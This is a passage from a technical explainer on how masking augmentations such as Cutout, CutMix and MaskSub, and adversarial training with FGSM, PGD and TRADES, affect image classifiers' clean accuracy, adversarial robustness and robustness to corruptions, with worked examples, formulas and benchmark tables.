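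- Ordinary training learns only the common features. Its test accuracy is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \rho_k$, where the sum runs over the rare and extremely rare features.
- Cutout also learns the rare features. Its accuracy is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \rho_k$, where the sum runs over the extremely rare features only.
- CutMix learns all the features, and its accuracy is close to 1.

The factor ½ comes from the coin tosses. The CutMix result is slightly weaker in one respect: it guarantees this accuracy only at some point during training, while the other two results hold at every step from some point on.

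With the frequencies from the simulation, ordinary training should reach an accuracy of 1 − ½ × (0.15 + 0.05) = 90%, Cutout 1 − ½ × 0.05 = 97.5%, and CutMix nearly 100%. These are all clean accuracies, so in this model, hiding part of the training images can improve predictions on whole ones.

The same reasoning applies to a distribution shift. Suppose the networks stay as they are, but the common, rare and extremely rare features now appear in test images with frequencies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. This might happen if most training photographs showed cats from the front and the new camera photographs them mostly from behind. Each network still correctly classifies nearly all images that contain a feature it has learned, and half of the others. This gives an accuracy of 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 60% for ordinary training and 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 85% for Cutout.

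| Training method | Features learned | Accuracy at 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Accuracy at 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | common | 90% | 60% |
| Cutout | common and rare | 97.5% | 85% |
| CutMix | all | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last column is an illustration, not a theorem from the paper, although the accuracies for each kind of feature come from the paper's proofs. Cutout's lead over ordinary training grows from 7.5 points on clean data to 25 under shift, so a modest gain in clean accuracy can go with a large gain under shift. But the illustration covers only shifts that change which features appear, not how they look. Noise, blur or fog would damage the pixels within every patch, and the calculation gives no reason to expect masking to help with that.

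### How well the theory fits real networks

Oh and Yun first tested the theory in a simulation with 300 training images of three patches each and *d* = 2,000. As the theory predicted, ordinary training learned only the common features, Cutout learned the rare ones too, and CutMix learned all three kinds almost evenly. They saw the same pattern with ten filters per class instead of one.

The simulation does not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. If a feature's learning speed is measured by the number of images it occurs in, each common feature has a speed of about 120, each rare one about 22 and each extremely rare one about 7. On the same scale, dominant noise has a speed of 0.25² × 2,000 = 125 and background noise 0.15² × 2,000 = 45. Background noise is therefore faster than the rare features, whereas the theory assumes the opposite, yet Cutout still learned the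 rare features. The conclusion seems to hold beyond the conditions covered by the proof, but the order of speeds can't be the whole explanation in this small example.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the usual crops and flips reached a test accuracy of 95.16% with ordinary training, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. The order matches the theory, but the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence for or against it, since nobody knows how often each feature occurs in real photographs.

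Oh and Yun tested whether the gains came from rare features by training new networks on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and examining the errors on the other 90%. They used the C-score, a published measure of how regular an image is, which is lower for images harder to classify. The misclassified images had a mean C-score of 0.687 after ordinary training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. The images that only the masking methods got right included frogs of unusual colours.

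I would expect this pattern if the theory is right, but it is weak evidence for it, because almost any improvement to a classifier will fix the easier errors and leave the harder ones.

Oh and Yun also pasted parts of cat photographs into dog photographs and recorded how far each network's output for "dog" exceeded its output for "cat". The network trained with CutMix gave fewer extreme values, which fits the idea that no single patch dominates its output. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) offers related evidence from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute at each layer how much each patch should draw on every other. Of the training components tested on CIFAR-100, only CutMix made the early layers draw mainly on nearby patches. The paper attributes this to the network having to classify mixtures from a portion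 of each image, which requires local cues. The finding does not show that drawing on nearby patches is what raises accuracy.

The theory also implies that masking should help more when there are few training images, because fewer images then contain any given feature while the noise in each image is as strong as before. DeVries and Taylor's results are ambiguous on this. Cutout lowered error by 1.5 percentage points on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, by 0.8 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, and by 0.3 on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographs of house numbers. But the relative reductions in error were 10%, 20% and 19%, so the smallest was on the smallest dataset. The networks also differed between datasets.

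The theory's main limits are its assumptions. It covers a two-layer network with two filters and only two classes. The theorems describe what happens as *d* grows without limit, with far fewer images than dimensions. They also require the frequencies of the rare features to shrink towards zero as *d* grows, so applying the formulas to frequencies of 0.15 and 0.05 goes beyond what Oh and Yun prove, though their simulation with those values supports it. Each image in the model contains only one full-strength feature, whereas a photograph of a cat usually shows a face, ears and legs together.

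### A theory in which masking hides features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, drop the assumption of one feature per image. In their model, each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. Most images show both, and a few show only one. Random differences in the initial parameters lead the network to learn one feature first. The loss on most images is then small, so the network never learns the other feature. It fails on new images that show only the unlearned feature, so its accuracy on one-feature images is about 50%.

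When a network has learned only one of the two features that identify a class, masking sometimes hides that feature, and the loss on the masked image stays high until the network learns the other. Li and colleagues prove that, with many classes, a three-layer convolutional network trained with masking learns both features and correctly classifies nearly all images that show only one. If 10% of test images showed only one feature, clean accuracy would rise from 95% to nearly 100%.

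In Oh and Yun's theory, a mask helps when it covers noise and wastes the image when it covers the feature, whereas in Li and colleagues' theory, it has to cover a feature to help. The evidence on where to mask is mixed. In most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, protecting informative regions from masking improved clean accuracy, which favours Oh and Yun's theory. But DeVries and Taylor's targeted version of Cutout, which covered informative regions, did as well as a random square. Both mechanisms may well operate in real networks.

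Li and colleagues support their theory with clean accuracies on CIFAR-100. These are their results for VGG-16, an older convolutional network:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.69% |
| Cutout | 66.86% |
| Mixup | 67.41% |
| Random cropping | 69.27% |
| CutMix | 71.53% |

CutMix is expected to do best because it both removes features and mixes images. The theorem on mixing alone predicts a benefit on noisier images and none on ordinary ones, yet Mixup raised ordinary test accuracy by 3.7 points, which is a problem for the theory.

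Random cropping did better than Cutout here. Cropping also removes part of the image, so its benefit should overlap with that of masking. DeVries and Taylor's results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, Cutout lowered the error of a WideResNet by 1.4 points without crops and flips and by 0.8 points with them.

### How much to hide

Both theories imply a limit to useful masking. In Oh and Yun's model with eight patches, hiding one, two, three or four of them removes the dominant noise and spares the feature in 12.5%, 21%, 27% and 29% of copies. The share that loses the feature rises faster, from 12.5% to 25%, 37.5% and 50%. These copies contain nothing related to the label except, at best, a faint common feature, so the network can fit them only by memorising noise. The theorems do not identify the best number of patches to hide, because they give the same accuracy for any number below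 half.

In practice, people choose the size by trial on held-out images. DeVries and Taylor's choices for Cutout varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Classes | Image side in pixels | Side of the square | Share hidden if the square fits inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 | 8 | 6% |
| SVHN | 10 | 32 | 20 | 39% |
| STL-10, without crops and flips | 10 | 96 | 24 | 6% |
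| STL-10, with crops and flips | 10 | 96 | 32 | 11% |

They explain the small square for CIFAR-100 by its number of classes, but that can't be the only factor, since three of these datasets have ten classes and their best squares cover from 6% to 39% of the image. A size that works on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right size for another.

### Heavy masking in a second branch

Some methods that train without labels work well even though they hide more than half of each image and have the network reconstruct the missing part. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Masking meets Supervision* that classifiers trained with labels can also use such heavy masks if the masked images have an easier target than the true label.

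Their method, MaskSub, passes each training image through the same network twice. The main branch processes the whole image and learns from the true label, as in ordinary training. The sub-branch processes a copy with half its patches hidden, and its target is the set of probabilities that the main branch has just produced. The loss is the average of the two:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\bar{p}(x),\ p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

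CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, *y* is the true label, and *p*(*x*) and $p(\tilde{x})$ are the network's probabilities for the whole image and the masked copy. The bar means the program treats the target as a constant, so training cannot lower the second term by changing the prediction for the whole image to match the one for the masked copy.

Suppose that early in training, the network assigns a 20% probability to "toucan" for a whole photograph of a toucan. The target for the masked copy is then also 20%. When the probability for the whole photograph reaches 95%, the target rises to 95%, so the task gets harder as the network improves. Heo and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients from the sub-branch, which were small at first and grew during training.

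One experiment compared MaskSub with plain masking, which trains only on masked images and their true labels. The network, a medium-sized vision transformer called ViT-B, was trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs and reached 77.4% accuracy without masking.

| Share of patches hidden | Plain masking | MaskSub |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| 75% | 67.3% | 79.2% |

Each figure is an average of three runs. Plain masking at 50% also raised the loss on whole training images by about 9%, so the network had become worse at fitting the kind of image it is tested on. MaskSub lowered that loss by about 10%.

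The gains are smaller with longer training. At 400 epochs, with a strong existing training recipe, MaskSub raised the accuracy of four vision transformers by 0.6 or 0.7 points, for example from 83.5% to 84.1% for ViT-B. At 800 epochs the gains were 0.3 to 0.5 points. The second pass adds about 50% to a vision transformer's computation, because the transformer can skip the hidden patches. A convolutional network can't skip them, so its computation doubles.

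MaskSub adds computation to each epoch, so Heo and colleagues compared it with ordinary training for more epochs. For ViT-B, 400 epochs with MaskSub took 25 days on one GPU and reached 84.1% accuracy, while 600 ordinary epochs took 26 days and reached 83.7%. For the smaller ViT-S, the gap in longer runs was only 0.1 points, with MaskSub at 81.7% and ordinary training at 81.6%. With ResNet-50, 600 ordinary epochs reached 80.4% and 300 epochs with MaskSub reached 80.0%, though the ordinary run also took more GPU time.

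Much of the benefit comes from the softer target. When Heo and colleagues removed it from the sub-branch, the gain at 400 epochs fell to 0.1 points for both ViT-S and ViT-B. They also tested a version that kept the softer target but replaced masking with dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero. With ViT-B, this version reached 83.8% and gained half as much as MaskSub. MaskSub is therefore good evidence that heavy masking doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy, but only part of its improvement comes from masking.

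Heavy masks can still hurt accuracy on some tasks. When Heo and colleagues used MaskSub to adapt a trained ViT-B to other datasets, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.8% on a set of car models but fell from 91.9% to 89.6% on CIFAR-100. To avoid the loss of detail, *MaskAnyNet* (2025) adds a second branch that learns from the hidden regions and combines the result with what the network learned from the visible ones. It reports consistent gains over its baselines.

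MaskSub also improved accuracy on shifted images, but the gains varied widely. For ViT-B after 800 epochs, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on clean images, 5.1 on ImageNet-A, 1.5 on ObjectNet, and only 0.3 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. The large gain on ImageNet-A resembles the worked example, in which a small gain in clean accuracy came with a large gain under shift. It is an imperfect test of that idea, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a standard network misclassified, and better classifiers of any kind tend to gain more on such images than on ordinary ones.

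## How adversarial training works and when it costs clean accuracy

In adversarial training, unlike random masking, the change to each image depends on the network. Before each parameter update, the algorithm searches for the most harmful small change to each training image, and the network then trains on the changed images with their original labels. This makes the network much harder to attack but usually lowers its clean accuracy. The size of the drop depends heavily on the perturbation radius, which limits how much each image can change, and researchers disagree about whether the drop is avoidable.

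### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimise the loss that each image has after the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

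Here $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$. It has one number per colour value, so a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 numbers. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change while the network stays fixed. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. The two steps have to alternate because a change that fools the network now may not fool it after the next update.

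The condition $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, called an L∞ limit, means that no colour value may change by more than ε. Some papers instead use an L2 limit, which restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can then alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Values of ε under the two limits can't be compared directly.

If the objective is close to zero, no permitted change to the training images fools the network, whichever attack produces it. But nobody can exactly compute the inner maximum, the highest loss a permitted change can cause, for a large network. In practice, training relies on a search for high-loss changes, and the guarantee can fail if the search misses a worse one.

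### FGSM and PGD

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, the one-step attack that Chun and colleagues used in their tests. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction. This is the worst possible change within ε for a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation of it for a neural network, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

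Such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across many colour values. Suppose a classifier's output is a weighted sum of 3,072 colour values, and every weight has size *m*. Moving each value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by 3,072 × ε × *m*. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total shift is typically about √3,072 ≈ 55 times ε × *m*. The targeted change is therefore about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size.

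For the same reason, training with random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked with FGSM. Training with random noise of the same size gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

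Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM idea in smaller steps:

1. Add a random change within the radius to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value of the changed image.
3. Move each colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result.

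In a formula, where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for the cutting back in step 4:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues train with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the scale from 0 to 255. For example, the random change might move a colour value from 100 to 103. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the program cuts 109 back to 108, the maximum that ε allows. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with about twice as much for one-step FGSM.

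Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds close to the worst allowed change to an image by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A much worse change could still exist, but other gradient-based searches would probably miss it too.

FGSM is less reliable than PGD for training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large radii resisted the narrow set of changes FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on clean images. At small radii, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so the two methods find similar changes and FGSM, which needs less computation, is good enough.

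### The cost at standard radii

With ε = 0, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03.

At this radius, Mądry and colleagues' network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and an accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Clean accuracy fell much less on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. At a radius of 0.3, it was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, and accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked MNIST digits lowered clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

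The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training gave the same networks good accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimates how much adversarial training typically reduces clean accuracy, using 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained networks. The table covers the 90 models for which Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

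| Dataset | Attack limit | Models | Mean loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 |

These figures are rough, because the ordinary networks come from other projects with different training recipes, and some of the robust ones had extra training data. The direction is still clear, because only two of 184 robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each, even when Bunzel includes models that he could match only to a similar architecture. All the models in the ranking are attacked at these standard radii, so the comparison provides little evidence about training with much smaller radii.

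### An example in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple classification task in which no method can achieve both high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability (cat or dog, say), and each example has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, $x_1$, equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise.
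- Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with a small mean in the direction of *y* and a variance of 1.

Suppose there are 100 weak features with mean 0.2*y*. The sign of a single one matches the label only 58% of the time, but their sum has mean 20*y* and standard deviation 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. The best classifier uses all the features. It adds up the log-odds, the logarithm of how much more probable one label is than the other:

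$$\log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid x)}{P(y=-1 \mid x)} = 2.94\, x_1 + 0.4\sum_{i=2}^{101} x_i$$

2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. If the total is positive, the classifier labels the image "cat". For a cat, the weak features contribute 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the strong feature adds or subtracts 2.94. The total is positive for 99.7% of cats whose strong feature is right and 89.7% of those whose strong feature is wrong. The same percentages of dogs get a negative total, so overall accuracy is 99.2%.

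An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.2*y* to −0.2*y*, so they look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature keeps its sign, since its magnitude can only fall from 1 to 0.6. The accuracy of a classifier that uses both weak and strong features falls to 9.8%, even if it uses only the sign of the strong feature, which the attack can't change. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone gets 95% on both clean and attacked examples.

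No classifier can avoid this. Among the examples with $x_1 = +1$, which are most of the cats and the few dogs whose strong feature is wrong, only the weak features distinguish cats from dogs. The attack gives the cats' weak features the same distribution as those of the unattacked dogs. Any classifier therefore labels the attacked cats correctly at exactly the same rate as it mistakes these dogs for cats. A classifier with high clean accuracy must rarely make this mistake, so it must get most of the attacked cats wrong.

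Tsipras and colleagues derive a bound from this argument. If clean accuracy is 1 − δ, adversarial accuracy is at most (0.95/0.05) × δ = 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19% under attack, while one with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%. More data does not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

Adversarial training at this radius leads a linear classifier to use only the strong feature. Under attack, each weak feature points toward the wrong class on average, so any positive weight on it raises the loss. A negative weight doesn't help, because the attacker then shifts the feature in the opposite direction.

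The loss of clean accuracy shrinks quickly at smaller radii. An attack with ε below 0.2 reduces the mean of each weak feature to 0.2 − ε, and the best response is to reduce that feature's weight from 0.4 to 2 × (0.2 − ε). The following figures are calculated from the model, not taken from the paper, and assume that both classifiers use the sign of the strong feature.

| Radius ε | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, adversarial training |
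|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 95.0% | 74.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.4 | 95.0% | 9.8% | 95.0% |

Ordinary training gives a clean accuracy of 99.2%. Adversarial training lowers this by 0.7 points at a radius of 0.1 and by 4.2 points at 0.2. Beyond 0.2, clean accuracy stops falling because the classifier has already discarded all the weak features.

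### Masking in the same example

Tsipras and colleagues do not discuss masking, so the following derivation of its effect in their model is not theirs.

Suppose training sets randomly chosen features to zero, regardless of their values or the label. A hidden feature carries no information, so the correct log-odds for a masked example are the sum of the contributions from the remaining features. The formula above gives this sum, because a feature with the value zero adds zero. The same classifier is therefore best for both whole and masked examples. In this model, a network that can represent the formula will, with enough data, reach 99.2% accuracy on clean examples and 9.8% under attack, whether or not it trains with masking.

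The result assumes that the features are independent given the label, so that their log-odds add, and that zero is a neutral value for masked features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent given the label. The derivation also applies to the best possible classifier, whereas in Oh and Yun's theory masking helps because ordinary training stops before the network has learned the rare features. The two results are compatible because masking can improve what a network learns from limited training without stopping it from using features that an attacker can reverse.

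### Explanations of the trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the data itself. They found some support for this in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. When they used only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, ordinary training gave a fairly robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a similar explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who think that images contain patterns that predict the label well but are sensitive to small changes.

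Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to too little data. They describe cases where a classifier could be perfectly accurate with and without an attack, yet training on altered copies of a limited set of examples still raises clean error. If they are right, more images should reduce the loss, even without labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first labels the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and extra images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* lists this among the methods that improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

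Other evidence fits the data explanation less well. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were few, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. If scarce data were the whole explanation, one might expect the opposite. Their datasets may still have been too small for the loss to shrink again. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work on CIFAR-10 in which larger networks and large synthetic datasets kept raising adversarial accuracy, though it plateaued near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people.

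A third explanation is that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but existing training methods fail to find one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images of different classes in the standard datasets are further apart than twice the usual radius. If so, the permitted changes around one image never overlap with those around an image of another class, so some classifier could label all of them correctly.

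However, separation within a dataset is weak evidence that the trade-off can be avoided. If we draw a cat and a dog from Tsipras and colleagues' example with 100 weak features, the probability that no weak feature differs by more than 0.8, twice the radius of 0.4, is about 0.41 to the power of 100, effectively zero. Any dataset of realistic size drawn from that model would therefore be well separated, even though the trade-off there is unavoidable. Whether the trade-off can be avoided depends on whether a rule that separates the training images also works on new ones.

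Better methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy a good deal. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies the attack radius during training, from zero up to 8/255. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it reports 94.2% accuracy on clean images, 89.0% at a radius of 1/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% on attacked ones, though the attacks in the two papers may not be equally strong. Ordinary training of a WideResNet-28-10 gives about 96%, so adversarial training now lowers clean accuracy by around two points instead of eight.

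In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace part of the loss in clean accuracy to training images close to the boundary between two classes. Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they identified the correctly classified images that an attack could cause the model to misclassify with a tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the changes to these images during training hardly affected adversarial accuracy, and with a suitable reduction clean accuracy rose. When they reduced the changes to all the other images instead, adversarial accuracy fell sharply. So the usual procedure apparently loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. They report better clean and adversarial accuracy for their full method than for earlier adversarial training methods, but this doesn't show that it matches ordinary training on clean images.

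Some methods let the user choose the balance directly. The best known is TRADES, from 2019, whose objective *SORA* (2026) gives in this form, with β for the weight of the second term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(h_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the worst change to the image shifts the network's probabilities, whether or not its prediction on the clean image was correct. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy, and the usual value for CIFAR-10 is 6.

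The three explanations are compatible. The improvement on CIFAR-10 suggests that the training method caused much of the original loss in clean accuracy there, but it does not show that the remaining loss can be eliminated. Much of the far larger gaps that Bunzel found on CIFAR-100 also remains unexplained.

### Losses under fog and low contrast

An attack of radius 8/255 changes an image far less than the corruptions in the benchmarks do, so protection against the attack may not carry over to the corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks from other papers, and both did about ten points worse than ordinary networks on ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy for seven of the 15 corruptions. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also has an extra layer for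 removing noise.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
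| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Mean of all 15 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Fog and contrast account for about half of the total loss in both networks. Both corruptions shrink the differences between pixels, and a network that has learned to ignore small differences may have little information left to use. A related explanation involves spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Pixelation, which removes fine detail, did less damage to the adversarially trained networks than to the ordinary ones.

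Part of the loss arises because the adversarially trained model is a worse classifier overall. In a separate test, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on corrupted images by less than it lowered clean accuracy, but the model was still less accurate than the ordinary one on both.

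Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, found a similar loss when they continued training an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with PGD at a radius of 0.03, or about 8/255. Clean error rose from 20.9% to 32.2%, and average error on ImageNet-C rose from 58.1% to 71.4%. Clean error also became more uneven across the 1,000 classes, with its standard deviation rising from 15.7 to 17.8 points.

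They then added extra outputs to the network and trained it to predict the kind of alteration as well as the class. This reduced clean error to 26.7% and corruption error to 66.4%, both still higher than with ordinary training. Error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%. That last result needs checking with stronger attacks, because it implies an accuracy of 67%, while the ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison reach at most about 64% at a radius of 4/255, roughly half the radius used here.

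Adversarial training can also use attacks that resemble common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate noise that fools the classifier as often as possible, and trained the classifier on this noise. The generator learns a distribution of noise rather than a separate change for each image. Among the versions that used no other augmentations and avoided noise too similar to the benchmark's, the best raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.4% and left clean accuracy at 76.1%. On corruptions other than noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.0%. However, training on this worst-case noise protects much less against ordinary adversarial attacks than standard adversarial training does.

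### Training with a small radius

Kireev and colleagues think that earlier papers reported poor results on corruptions because they used networks trained to resist attacks without adjusting the radius. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. A radius of 1/255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 82.7%, from 74.5% with ordinary training, while the usual radius of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%.

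They suggest that two effects compete as the radius grows. Training against small changes makes the network more stable, but too large a drop in clean accuracy also lowers corruption accuracy. The radius that best protects against attacks is therefore too large for corruptions. They used one-step FGSM for the small radii.

The table gives their results at the best radius for each limit. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth class of ImageNet.

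| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial, L∞ | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial, L2 | 86.3% | 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version loses 1.8 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 8.1 on corrupted ones. On a mixture of the two, it would make fewer errors overall if more than about 18% of the images were corrupted, since 0.18 × 8.1 ≈ 0.82 × 1.8. This assumes that the corruptions resemble those in CIFAR-10-C.

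The ImageNet-100 results are much less encouraging, with gains of 0.2 and 0.9 points. Trying many radii and reporting the best could account for much of gains this small. A small radius avoids the heavy losses that Rusak and colleagues saw on ImageNet, but there is little sign that it helps much on photographs of that size.

L2 adversarial training improved average accuracy in each of the four groups of corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, but accuracy fell on fog and contrast, as it did with the other training methods that Kireev and colleagues compared. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely on CIFAR-10-C, with the average gap between the two falling from 16.6 to 10.8 points for L∞ adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, this gap grew from 10.0 to 12.4 points with L∞ training and shrank slightly with L2 training.

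Kireev and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave higher accuracy on corrupted images than either form of adversarial training. Accuracy was 93.2% on clean images and 85.0% on corrupted ones, compared with 92.5% and 80.5% when they added noise to every image. The comparison with adversarial training favours noise somewhat, because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

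The two noise results differ because of a kind of overfitting. A network trained only on noisy images has its lowest loss near the training noise level and a higher loss on images with less noise. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because its objective covers every change up to the radius, including small ones.

### Methods that report gains in both

Adversarial training with the small radius used by Kireev and colleagues still loses some clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues, however, reported gains on both clean and corrupted images with AdvProp, a method they introduced in 2020 that trains on both clean and attacked images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Attacked images have different means and spreads from clean ones, so a mixture of the two can give a poor scale for both. AdvProp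 gives the attacked images their own normalisation layers and shares all the other parameters. At test time the network uses only the layers for clean images.

Kireev and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, without separate layers, could do about as well as AdvProp on common corruptions. AdvProp may therefore not need the layers for this. They may still matter for clean accuracy, which none of the adversarially trained networks in that study improved.

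Pyramid adversarial training, by Herrmann and colleagues (2022), instead changes the attack so that it combines changes at several scales. It can alter large blocks of pixels by a lot, as long as all the pixels in a block change by the same amount, but can alter single pixels only a little. The coarse changes look more like a difference in lighting than like the fine speckle that PGD produces. For vision transformers on ImageNet, Herrmann and colleagues report higher accuracy on both clean images and several shifted test sets.

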